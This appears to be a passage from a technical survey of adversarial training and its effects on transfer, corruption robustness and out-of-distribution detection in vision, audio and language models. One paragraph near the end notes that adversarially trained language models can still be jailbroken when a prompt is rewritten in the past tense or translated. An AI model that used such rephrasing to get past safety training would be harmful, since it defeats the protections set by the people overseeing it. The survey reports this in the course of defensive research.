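| Shafahi and colleagues, L∞ 5/255 | 88.33 | 68.88 |
| Salman and colleagues, ordinary | 78.16 | 55.57 |
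| Salman and colleagues, L∞ 4/255 | 93.35 | 77.17 |
| Salman and colleagues, L∞ 8/255 | 93.68 | 76.70 |

The two groups' results differ by 5 to 8 points for robust networks, but by 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on CIFAR-100 for ordinary ones, so they disagree mostly about how well an ordinary ResNet-50 transfers. The groups trained the final layer for different lengths of time (50 and 150 passes through the data), and neither paper identifies what caused the gap. On CIFAR-10, the best L∞ result of Salman and colleagues would be about 3 points ahead of the stronger ordinary network of Shafahi and colleagues, compared with 15 points ahead of their own. This comparison is rough because it mixes two training procedures, but it suggests that much of the well-known 14-point gain comes from a weak baseline.

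Shafahi and colleagues also transferred networks from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, whose images are the same size. The robust network, trained at 8/255, reached 72.05% accuracy, compared with 83.05% for the ordinary one. This is consistent with robust ImageNet networks doing well on CIFAR mainly because the images are enlarged, but the gap may also arise because 8/255 is a large perturbation budget for such a small source dataset.

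The other disagreement is about the best budget. Salman and colleagues found that larger budgets worked best for CIFAR than for their other targets, while Utrera and colleagues found that smaller ones did. They can both be right because they compared CIFAR with different datasets. Salman and colleagues' other targets are mostly sharp photographs, for which the best L2 budgets were around a tenth of the best ones for CIFAR. Utrera and colleagues compared CIFAR mainly with digits and characters. With 1,600 images, raising the L∞ budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 44.49% to 40.82% but raised it on KMNIST from 83.66% to 85.52%.

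The two groups also tested different ranges of budgets. An L∞ budget of 4/255 allows a change with an L2 length of about 6, so even the "small" budget of Utrera and colleagues exceeds the largest L2 budget that Salman and colleagues tried. Together, the results suggest small budgets for sharp photographs, medium ones for CIFAR and large ones for digits and characters. Image size can explain the difference between sharp photographs and CIFAR, but not the one between CIFAR and digits, which are about equally small. Utrera and colleagues offer a more plausible explanation for that difference, which is that CIFAR photographs share useful low-level features with ImageNet and training against large perturbations destroys those features. Neither group tested the same networks on all three kinds of images.

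### Does the robustness move too?

All the accuracies so far are for unattacked target images. Whether the adapted network also resists attacks on its new task depends heavily on how much of it the developer retrains.

Shafahi and colleagues froze all but the last layer of their adversarially trained ImageNet network and trained that layer on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The resulting network classified 22.66% of images correctly under a 20-step attack at 5/255, compared with about 27% for the source network on ImageNet. With an ordinarily trained source network, accuracy was practically zero. Most of the robustness therefore transferred without any adversarial examples from CIFAR-10, but adversarial training directly on CIFAR-10 achieved 53.11%.

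Retraining more layers on ordinary images destroys this inheritance. Shafahi and colleagues divided a robust CIFAR network into 17 blocks and retrained progressively more of them. Robustness held up when they retrained only the final layers, then dropped suddenly as they went deeper. To limit the damage they added a penalty to the training loss:

loss on the target task + λ · ‖z(x) − z₀(x)‖

Here z(x) is the list of features the network computes for image x, z₀(x) is the list the original robust network computed for the same image, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes differences between them. Moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 with almost no penalty gave 89.07% clean accuracy and 0.61% accuracy under attack at 8/255. With λ = 0.01, the figures were 77.73% and 17.55%. Freezing all the features gave 72.05% and 17.70%, so the penalty recovered more than 5 points of clean accuracy with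 almost no loss of robustness. A trade-off remained, since the ordinary source network reached 83.05% clean accuracy.

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) extends the result for frozen features to ResNets pre-trained by self-supervision, which uses unlabeled images. Networks that were more vulnerable on ImageNet also tended to be more vulnerable on new tasks when only a final linear layer changed. A developer who plans to keep the network frozen can therefore learn something about its weaknesses by testing it on ImageNet.

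After full fine-tuning, a network's robustness on ImageNet does not reliably predict its robustness on the new task, even to random corruptions such as blur, noise and snow. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, fully fine-tuned four of Salman and colleagues' robust ResNet-50s to detect objects in COCO images and to label every pixel in ADE20K scenes. The network trained with the smallest perturbation budget, 0.1, lost the least accuracy of the four on corrupted ImageNet images, but after fine-tuning it lost the largest share of its score to corruption.

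Yamada and Otani's results support the claim that how networks rank on ImageNet doesn't predict how they rank on the target task. This is narrower than their conclusion that adversarial training doesn't help robustness carry over to new tasks. Networks trained with larger perturbation budgets did lose a smaller share of their score under corruption, but they also started from lower scores on clean images. For example, a detector that falls from 40 to 25 loses a larger share of its score than one that falls from 30 to 20, but it is still the better detector.

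Architecture mattered more in Yamada and Otani's experiments. After full fine-tuning, an ordinary Swin Transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches) was more robust to corruption in COCO and ADE20K images than ResNet-50s of similar size that had trained on deliberately corrupted images. They suggest that fine-tuning can erase robustness stored in the weights but doesn't change the architecture. CIFAR-10 was an exception, since no kind of special training helped there and the plain ResNet-50 lost the least performance.

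### Vision transformers

More recent work on robustness to attack generally includes adversarial examples in fine-tuning. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, started from two vision transformers adversarially trained on ImageNet and adapted them to five target tasks. The table shows their Swin transformer at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy (%), then accuracy under a ten-step attack. In both columns, the model was fine-tuned with seven-step adversarial examples from the target task.

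| Target | All weights retrained | Only the last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.51 / 60.08 | 85.51 / 35.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.35 / 36.17 | 68.15 / 24.75 |
| Flowers | 80.06 / 48.43 | 80.66 / 41.63 |
| Caltech-256 | 76.33 / 50.24 | 85.76 / 53.43 |
| Dogs | 65.28 / 24.48 | 88.02 / 34.15 |

On CIFAR, retraining the whole network makes it much more robust. On Dogs, it lowers both accuracy figures, probably because the dataset's images come from ImageNet and retraining damages suitable features the network already has. In a test on 1,000 images, a stronger set of attacks lowered the table's best robust accuracy on Dogs from 34.15% to 26.3%, so the other robust accuracies are probably somewhat too high as well.

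Full fine-tuning on Caltech-256 took 13.5 hours with seven-step adversarial examples and 2.3 hours without them. Single-step attacks cut the time for adversarial fine-tuning to about a quarter and lowered robustness by only 1.4 points on average at 8/255. Starting from a robust model seems to protect the network from the overfitting that Mądry and colleagues saw with single-step training, at least at ordinary perturbation sizes, but the overfitting returned at 16/255 when Zhao and Bagchi retrained all the weights.

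They didn't include an ordinary source network as a control, so their results don't show whether starting from a robust network improves a vision transformer's clean accuracy, as it did for some ResNets. Many developers have only an ordinary pre-trained network to start from, which can lead to poor transfer. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) proposes addressing this by changing ε on a schedule during fine-tuning.

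### CLIP and zero-shot tasks

CLIP, a model released by OpenAI, allows a harder test of generality because it can perform a new task without any training on it, which is called zero-shot classification. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give matching outputs for a picture and its caption. To classify a photograph, it compares the picture with a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each possible class and picks the closest match. Ordinary CLIP is accurate across many tasks but has almost no resistance to attack.

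The common remedy is to fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on adversarial examples from ImageNet. TeCoA trains the encoder to match each attacked image with the correct class name, while FARE works on the encoder's features without using labels. Both methods make CLIP more robust on tasks outside ImageNet but reduce its original performance on them. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared both methods with ΔCLIP, a model they trained adversarially from the start on a billion-scale collection of web images. The table shows results for an attack with an L∞ budget of 4/255, using the more robust versions of TeCoA and FARE.

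| Model | ImageNet, clean (%) | ImageNet, attacked (%) | Finds the right caption for a COCO photo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 76.6 | 0 | 58.0 |
| TeCoA | 74.9 | 42.5 | 32.9 |
| FARE | 70.8 | 35.4 | 45.9 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 60.0 | 68.4 |

TeCoA, which was trained on ImageNet, lost less than 2 points there but 25 points on finding captions, a task it was not trained on. This general-purpose model shows the opposite pattern from the robust networks of 2020, which lost accuracy on ImageNet and sometimes gained it on other tasks. Part of the loss on captions may come from fine-tuning on a narrow dataset, which can erode CLIP's broader abilities even with clean images.

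Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, tested whether the training data and objective caused the damage to zero-shot ability. They kept the adversarial examples but replaced ImageNet with a million pictures and captions from the web. The attacker altered all the pictures in a batch together so that they no longer matched their captions, and the encoder learned to restore the matches, much as in CLIP's original training. This worked better on 14 classification datasets than fine-tuning on ImageNet classes, so much of the damage is avoidable. A penalty on drift in an attacked image's features mainly protected clean accuracy, while a similar penalty on the matching scores mainly improved robustness.

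ΔCLIP found captions more accurately than ordinary CLIP, but adversarial training may not be the reason. ΔCLIP is also a larger network, it was trained on a larger and different collection of images, and half of its captions were synthetic ones written to be more informative. Separating these effects would require a comparison with an ordinary network of the same size trained on the same data. The result does show that a robust model can do well on tasks it was never trained for.

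ΔCLIP's robustness also carried over to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. When Wang and colleagues used ΔCLIP as LLaVA's image encoder, LLaVA became much harder to attack, even without adversarial training of its own. Adversarially training LLaVA as well improved its robustness further, but the same training collapsed when the encoder was ordinary CLIP.

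## Experiments on ordinary and shifted data in images and sound

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, but training on ordinary and attacked images together can raise it above that of standard training, provided the network handles the two kinds of image slightly differently. On shifted data, the result depends on the type of shift and the perturbation budget. Small budgets often help with noise and blur, while large ones can seriously reduce accuracy.

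### Separate statistics for attacked images

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known method of this kind, AdvProp, in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. It changes batch normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside a network on a similar scale. For each feature, a batch-normalisation layer computes the mean μ and variance σ² over the current batch of images and replaces every value x with

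γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + κ) + β

Here κ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns the scale γ and the shift β. The layer keeps running averages of μ and σ² for use at test time, when images may arrive one by one.

An attack can shift these statistics. Suppose a feature has a mean of 1 on ordinary images and 3 on attacked ones, with a variance of 1 in each group. In a half-and-half batch, the mean and variance are both 2, which fits neither group. Many networks set negative values to zero after normalization. If the feature follows a bell curve in each group and β is 0, only 16% of ordinary images keep a positive value, instead of the 50% that would if the layer used their own mean.

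AdvProp gives the network a second set of batch-normalisation layers, used only for attacked images. All the other weights are shared. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of ordinary images and attack them with a five-step L∞ search, running the network with the second set of layers.
2. Compute the loss on the ordinary images with the main set.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images with the second set.
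4. Add the two losses and update the weights.

After training, the developer discards the second set, so the finished network is no larger or slower than an ordinary one. The table shows the results for EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs chosen because ordinary networks misclassify them, and Stylized-ImageNet replaces the textures in photographs with those of paintings. ImageNet-C applies artificial noise, blur, weather effects and compression to photographs. The ImageNet-C score measures error, scaled so that AlexNet, an older network, scores 100.

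| Test set | Ordinary training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy (%) | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy (%) | 37.7 | 44.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy (%) | 21.8 | 26.6 |
| ImageNet-C, error score (lower is better) | 59.4 | 52.9 |

The gains are much larger on shifted images than on ordinary ones, but each training step takes about seven gradient computations instead of one. Xie and colleagues also found that small networks did better when trained with weaker attacks.

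To test whether the second set of layers mattered, they trained a model on the same mixture with a single set shared by both kinds of images. It was less accurate on ordinary images than the model trained with AdvProp. Adding attacked images to the ordinary training data therefore does not automatically help.

*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) separated the two kinds of image more completely by training one copy of a network on ordinary images and another on attacked ones. The researchers kept a running average of the two copies' weights and, from epoch 75 of 120, reset both copies to this average every five epochs. The finished model is the average, so it is the same size as one ordinary network. The table gives accuracy (%) for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attack column uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

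| Training | Clean images | Corrupted images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images only | 84.32 | 75.20 | 44.37 |
| Both kinds, one network | 87.34 | 75.21 | 40.06 |
| Both kinds, separate copies | 89.09 | 77.67 | 46.07 |

Adding ordinary images to the adversarial training of a single network improved clean accuracy by 3 points, but it did not improve accuracy on corrupted images and it reduced robustness. Using separate copies of the network improved all three. This agrees with the AdvProp result. Unlike AdvProp, however, this method has no second set of normalisation layers, so the benefit seems to come more generally from separating ordinary and adversarial training.

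Vision transformers typically normalise each image on its own, so AdvProp's solution doesn't apply to them directly. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, changed the attack instead. Their attack alters an image at several scales at once, from single pixels to large blocks, and allows bigger changes at coarser scales. Training also switches off random parts of the network, a common way to prevent overfitting, and they found it important to switch off the same parts for an image and its attacked copy. A mid-sized transformer, ViT-B, gained 1.82 points on ImageNet and 1.76 to 15.68 points on seven measures of robustness to shifted data.

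### Noise, blur, fog and low contrast

AdvProp and its successors change more than the training images, so their results don't show how plain adversarial training affects accuracy on corrupted data. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) tested plain adversarial training in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, using CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet. It improved accuracy on corrupted images when the perturbation budget was well chosen and much smaller than those usually used to resist attacks. It also added to the gains from other ways of varying the training images.

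Adding Gaussian noise to the training images helped too, but the networks overfitted to the strength of noise used in training and did worse at other strengths. Adversarial training did better than this simple form of noise training, as it did in the transfer tests of Utrera and colleagues.

Average accuracy across corruptions can improve even when accuracy on some of them falls. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that adversarial training helped with noise and most kinds of blur but reduced accuracy under fog and low contrast, which mainly affect the coarse structure of an image.

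A simple example suggests why low contrast is a problem at large budgets. Suppose an object is brighter than its background by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reducing the contrast shrinks the difference to 0.05. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can darken the object and brighten the background by 0.031 each, which is enough to erase the difference. Training against that attacker teaches the network to ignore differences this small, but a low-contrast image has only small differences left. At 1/255, the attacker can close a gap of only 0.008, so the network can still use a difference of 0.05.

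A higher score on corrupted images may reflect a better classifier overall or less sensitivity to corruption, and the *Generalist++* results include examples of both. Wang and colleagues added a third copy trained on L2 attacks and compared the result with standard adversarial training. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 3.7 points on clean images and 2.6 on corrupted ones, so the network lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than it did with standard adversarial training. For a wider network, WRN-32-10, accuracy rose by 2.3 points on clean images and 4.8 on corrupted ones, and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 it rose by 2.6 and 7.6. In these last two cases, the network became less sensitive to corruption.

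The comparison includes twelve other forms of adversarial training but no ordinary training, so it can't show whether adversarial training itself helped with corruption. Some of the competing methods also did implausibly badly. MSD, which is designed to resist attacks under several norms at once, had 82.91% clean accuracy with ResNet-18 but 45.79% on corrupted CIFAR-10. On a related test with sequences of gradually changing images, it scored 48.03% with ResNet-18 and 85.75% with WRN-32-10. The two networks had similar clean accuracy, so this gap could come from a fault in the evaluation. These scores are therefore poor evidence that training against several norms harms performance on corrupted data.

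Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OODRobustBench*, tested whether robust models still resist attack when the data shift. They evaluated 706 models on attacked images under 23 data shifts, and against six kinds of attack outside the training threat model. Robustness fell sharply under shift, but the models that were most robust on the original data also tended to be the most robust on shifted data. The relationship was nearly linear, as Miller and colleagues found for ordinary accuracy. A developer can therefore roughly predict robustness on new data from tests on the original data. Li and colleagues predicted from this relationship that existing methods were unlikely to reach high robustness under shift.

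### Bird recordings from new places

Artificial corruptions may not resemble the changes in data that occur when a model is used. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch et al., 2025) studies a shift that arises naturally in wildlife monitoring. The training data come from Xeno-Canto, a public collection whose recordings usually feature one loud, clear bird. The test recordings come from microphones left running at seven sites, where species call over one another and over background noise. For each site, the researchers trained a model only on the species in that site's test set, so its errors can't be due to species missing from its training data.

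They converted each five-second clip into a spectrogram, an image of loudness at each pitch and time, and let the attacker change every value by up to 0.1 standard deviations. They trained two networks with the same main body. ConvNeXt ends in a standard classifier, while AudioProtoPNet compares parts of the spectrogram with typical patterns it has learned for each species. Ordinary training already included background noise, masked-out sections and mixtures of several recordings, so any gain from adversarial training is beyond what these provide.

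For each species, the researchers rank all the clips by the network's confidence that the species is present. The species' score is high if the clips that contain it rank near the top. The main score is the average over species, and a perfect result is 1. The table shows this score after ordinary training and after training on single-step attacks that raise the classification loss. The estimated shift measures how far apart the training and test clips lie in the features of a separate bird-sound model.

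| Test site | Estimated shift | ConvNeXt, ordinary / adversarial | AudioProtoPNet, ordinary / adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Basin | 10,925 | 0.25 / 0.31 | 0.25 / 0.32 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 9,368 | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.36 / 0.40 |
| NIPS4Bplus (Europe) | 8,724 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Sierra Nevada | 7,974 | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.30 / 0.35 |
| Sapsucker Woods | 7,945 | 0.37 / 0.44 | 0.37 / 0.44 |
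| Hawaii | 7,692 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| High Sierra Nevada | 7,621 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.46 / 0.50 |
| Mean | | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.38 / 0.42 |

Adversarial training raised the mean score by 8% for ConvNeXt and 11% for AudioProtoPNet. Training with a second kind of attack, which changes the network's internal features as much as possible without using the labels, gave smaller gains, to 0.39 and 0.41. All these scores are for field recordings without an attack, so they don't show whether adversarial training lowers scores on clear recordings like those in the training set.

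The evidence is weak for Heinrich and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial training is particularly useful when the shift is large. Across the seven sites, the rank correlation between the estimated shift and the gain was 0.43 for the loss-raising attack and 0.75 for the other. Neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.79 with so few sites. The site with the largest gain, Sapsucker Woods, had one of the smallest shifts.

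The benefit also depends on the measure. When scored only on whether its most confident guess was a bird in the clip, ConvNeXt barely improved on average, from 0.56 to 0.57. At High Sierra Nevada, this score fell from 0.61 to 0.53, even though the ranking score rose slightly.

The researchers chose the budget at an eighth site, Powdermill Nature Reserve. ConvNeXt scored 0.47 there with ordinary training, and 0.53, 0.56 and 0.54 with adversarial training at budgets of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.2. A budget of 0.001 therefore produced two-thirds of the gain from the best budget, 0.1. With the feature-changing attack, the score was 0.54 at every budget from 0.001 to 0.1.

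Much of the gain may therefore come from something other than the attack on the spectrogram. Whatever the input budget, the training method also perturbs the network's weights in a harmful direction at each step, which favours solutions that still work when the weights change slightly. Perturbing only the weights would separate the two effects. Without that comparison, the experiment is stronger evidence for the whole training method than for adversarial examples in particular.

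The networks developed little robustness to attack, so robustness is unlikely to explain the gain. They had trained against single-step attacks at 0.1, but a ten-step attack on the classification loss at 0.05 still reduced their scores by roughly 80% or more. They held up better against attacks on their internal features.

### Misleading backgrounds

The shifts so far make the input noisier or less clear. A model can also fail because it has learned a shortcut. In Waterbirds, an image dataset made to study this problem, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. A classifier that relies on the background does well on these images but fails on a water bird on land. Researchers call a cue like the background a spurious feature and the bird the core feature.

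Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs Between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training increased reliance on spurious features under L1 and L2 budgets, and under L∞ budgets when the spurious feature had a larger scale than the core one. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, then looked for conditions that reverse this effect.

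They fitted a linear classifier to clean data, moved every example by a fixed amount in the direction that hurt this classifier most, and fitted a second linear classifier to the altered examples. They then compared the two on balanced data, in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the answer. Under L∞ perturbations, the second classifier did better for a wide range of features if the spurious correlation was moderate. If the correlation was very strong, it did better only when the core feature was easier to separate into two classes than the spurious one. L2 perturbations brought no consistent gain.

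An invented example shows how the L∞ result can arise. Suppose the bird contributes a signal of 2 towards the right answer. The background signal is equally strong but matches the bird in only 70% of images, so it averages 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.5 subtracts 0.5 from each signal. The bird's signal falls by a quarter, to 1.5, while the background's average falls by more than half, to 0.3, so training on the altered examples should make a classifier rely more on the bird.

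Now suppose the background is twice as strong and matches the bird in 95% of images. Its average signal is 3.6, and the attack reduces it to 3.1, a loss of 14%. The bird's signal loses a larger share, so the classifier can do better by relying more on the background. An L2 attack changes each feature in proportion to the classifier's weight on it instead of subtracting the same amount from each, so it doesn't reduce the weaker signal by a larger share in this way.

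Simulations with ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the current classifier at every step, gave the same pattern. But Wang and colleagues ran all their experiments on artificial data with two features. They point out that it is hard to measure how separable a feature is in real data, so a developer can't yet use the result to predict whether adversarial training will help on a given set of photographs.

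### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

When an input belongs to none of the classes a model has learned, the best a system can do is detect that the input is unfamiliar. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested how training affects this ability. They applied 21 detection methods to each of 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways, including the adversarially trained ones from Salman and colleagues. The unfamiliar images came from eight datasets, ranging from species outside ImageNet's classes to handwritten digits.

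Each detection method scores how familiar an image is. The detection figures below are the percentage chance that a random ImageNet image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, averaged over all methods and datasets. Guessing would give 50.

| Training budget | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Detection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.90 | 88.90 |
| L2, 0.05 | 75.58 | 88.86 |
| L2, 0.5 | 73.22 | 87.50 |
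| L2, 1 | 70.50 | 85.99 |
| L2, 3 | 62.86 | 79.85 |
| L2, 5 | 56.15 | 74.45 |
| L∞, 0.5/255 | 73.75 | 87.25 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 63.94 | 80.26 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 54.55 | 70.62 |

Small budgets made almost no difference, and large ones made performance much worse. None of the adversarially trained networks did better than the one with a budget of zero, whereas a small budget did improve results on noise and blur. This limits the use of the most robust networks in open-ended settings, because a system that resists pixel noise may still accept an image of something it has never seen.

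Lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the decline. A network trained only on stylised images had 60.22% accuracy on ImageNet, less than the network with an L2 budget of 3, but its detection score of 84.65% was almost 5 points higher than that network's. High accuracy didn't ensure good detection either, as the most accurate of the 56 networks, at 80.92%, scored only 74.33% on detection. It was trained with a modern recipe that blends images together and softens the labels.

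Krumpl and colleagues observe that adversarial training narrows the gaps between the scores a network gives to different classes. Many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs treat a large gap as a sign of familiarity, so narrower gaps give them less information. Among networks with ordinary or lower accuracy, mostly adversarially trained ones, the performance of detection methods based on the network's confidence depended strongly on its accuracy. Methods that measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images depended less on accuracy. A developer who needs both a robust network and a detector of unfamiliar inputs should therefore test the two together, starting with the distance-based methods.

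## Experiments on language tasks

Adversarial training usually makes language models slightly more accurate on ordinary inputs, unlike most image models. In one well-controlled experiment, the gain carried over to tasks the model learned later. These gains come from training with attacks that don't change any words. Training on questions that people wrote to fool a model mostly helps with other questions written the same way.

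### Attacking text

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so someone attacking text has to swap, delete or misspell them, which may change the correct answer. Deleting "not" from "the plot was not dull" reverses the review. Replacing "bank" with "lender" is harmless in an article about mortgages but wrong in one about a river. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) points out that it is unclear how a program could make such edits safely without people to check them, because a word's meaning depends on its context.

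During training, they instead add a small change δ to the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, and keep the correct answer the same. The changed embeddings usually match no real word, so nobody could type the attack.

Zhu and colleagues call this attacker strictly stronger than one who edits text, but that is true only for edits that stay within the budget. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) say in *Small Data, Big Noise* that even a missing letter can make a model split a word into different pieces, which moves the input a long way in embedding space. They therefore train with real character edits.

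### FreeLB: perturbing embeddings during fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues wanted higher accuracy, not security. Their method, FreeLB, works like this for each batch of training text:

1. Add a small random δ to the embeddings.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards once, which gives the gradient of the loss for both the weights and δ.
3. Store 1/K of the weight gradient, where K is the number of passes.
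4. Move δ a fixed distance in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and pull it back if its length exceeds ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been K passes, then update the weights once with the stored total.

FreeLB updates the weights using all K perturbations computed for each text, while standard adversarial training uses only the last. FreeLB therefore minimises the average loss over K versions of the text, from slightly to heavily perturbed. The extra weight gradients take almost no additional compute, but each update still needs K passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

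Fine-tuning often uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each pass. If those parts change between passes, each step of the search for δ attacks a slightly different network. Keeping the same parts off for all K passes raised the score on CoLA, a test of whether a model can recognize grammatical sentences, from 69.31 to 71.12. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 67.57. Herrmann and colleagues found that keeping the same parts off was also important for vision transformers.

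On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the test score of the BERT-base model from 78.3 to 79.4. It raised the score of RoBERTa-large, a stronger successor to BERT, from 88.5 to 88.8, with seven networks combined for each task.

Gains were larger on development data, which researchers use while building a model, than on test data. FreeLB improved a single RoBERTa-large by an average of 0.9 points on the development data of eight GLUE tasks, and two-thirds of that came from CoLA and one other task. On the hidden CoLA test set, the combined RoBERTa networks gained only 0.2 points. The gain also shrank on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Accuracy rose from 77.56% to 78.81% on development data, but the test score of 72.2% was only 0.1 points above the published RoBERTa result. On two sets of school science questions, test scores rose by 0.7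 and 0.9 points.

These improvements show that adversarial training need not reduce clean accuracy, but they were all measured on the task used for fine-tuning, so they are not evidence of transfer to other tasks.

### ALUM: perturbing embeddings during pre-training

ALUM, the method in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, does allow a test of transfer, because it can apply adversarial training before the model meets its target task. BERT's pre-training consists mainly of filling in words hidden from ordinary text. ALUM adds a second term to the loss:

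L(f(x), y) + α · [ maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ), f(x)) ]

Here x is the text's embeddings, y is the hidden word and f(x) is the model's prediction. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalises differences between the model's predictions for the clean and perturbed text. Many gaps have several good answers. If the hidden word in "she poured a cup of ___" is "tea", "coffee" is also a reasonable prediction, and the second term doesn't penalise the model for favouring it. The researchers set α to 10 during pre-training and used a single search step for δ.

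"Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models" compares three versions of BERT-base pre-trained on Wikipedia. The ALUM version had 500,000 ordinary steps followed by 500,000 adversarial ones. The other two had only ordinary steps. One had a million, and the other had 1.6 million, which took about as long as ALUM. In the table, SQuAD is a set of questions about short passages, scored by how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another. All three models had the same ordinary fine-tuning for these tests.

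| Test | BERT, 1 million steps | BERT, 1.6 million steps | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 80.2 |
| MNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 84.4 | 84.8 | 86.1 |
| SQuAD with a distracting sentence (AddSent) | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| SQuAD with a distracting sentence (AddOneSent) | 64.8 | 65.7 | 69.8 |

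Training for longer explains between a quarter and a half of ALUM's lead over standard BERT on the first four tests. The rest, 0.8 to 2.4 points, is good evidence of transfer to a new task. ALUM also beat standard BERT by 0.8 to 2.3 points at finding names in biomedical text, which is quite unlike most of Wikipedia. That comparison didn't include the longer-trained BERT, so some of the gain may come from extra training.

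The last two rows test an unseen attack, since adding a distracting sentence is very different from making a small change to embeddings. ALUM's lead over the longer-trained BERT is larger there, at about 4 points, but these tests also leave more room for improvement. Of the points BERT missed, ALUM gained 12% on ordinary SQuAD 1.1 and 10% and 12% on the two attacked versions. ALUM therefore seems to improve reading comprehension in general, without adding any special resistance to distraction. The distracting sentences were also fixed in advance, so they weren't designed to fool ALUM.

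Adversarial training helps less when the starting model is stronger. Another 100,000 steps of ordinary pre-training raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on MNLI only from 90.2% to 90.3%, while the same number of ALUM steps raised it to 90.9%. The average gain from ALUM over the eight GLUE tasks was about 0.3 points.

### Larger generative models

Developers used to fine-tune a separate copy of a fairly small model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, for each task. Current models generate text and handle many tasks from a prompt. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) still includes adversarial training among five approaches to coping with shifted data, but there is only limited recent evidence that the accuracy gains persist in larger generative models.

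Some of that work continues in the older style. Cohen and colleagues applied embedding perturbations while training only a small set of weights, a common way to adapt large models with less compute. They report substantial improvements on noisy text, especially with few training examples, and larger gains than when they retrained the whole model. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a contest entry for judging an argument's logic separately from its content. A version with FreeLB scored 57.53, the same as one that used less compute by penalizing inconsistent predictions instead, so the team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger model.

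Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tested large language models on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They trained the models on instructions with shuffled words or with common words removed, and this sometimes improved performance even on the original benchmarks. But they didn't search for the most damaging changes, so their method is closer to training on random noise than to adversarial training.

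Other work, including *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), uses embedding perturbation to defend generative models against jailbreaks. But Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models still fail when someone rewrites a prompt in the past tense or translates it.

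### Questions written to fool a model

People can also write new training examples that a model gets wrong, which is called adversarial data collection. This isn't adversarial training in the strict sense, because the writers don't alter an existing input, but their examples can exploit weaknesses that no small change to embeddings would reach.

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used this method for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage makes a statement definitely true, definitely false, or neither. Paid workers wrote statements, saw the model's answer, and tried again if the model was right, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people checked the statements that fooled the model. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the new data and started another round. Three rounds produced about 163,000 training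 examples.

Adding adversarial examples to RoBERTa's ordinary training data raised its accuracy on the adversarial test set from 32.8%, about the level of guessing, to 53.7%. Accuracy on the older test sets, SNLI and MNLI, changed by less than half a point. When adversarial examples instead replaced ordinary ones, with the total unchanged, accuracy on the older sets changed by at most half a point and did not always rise.

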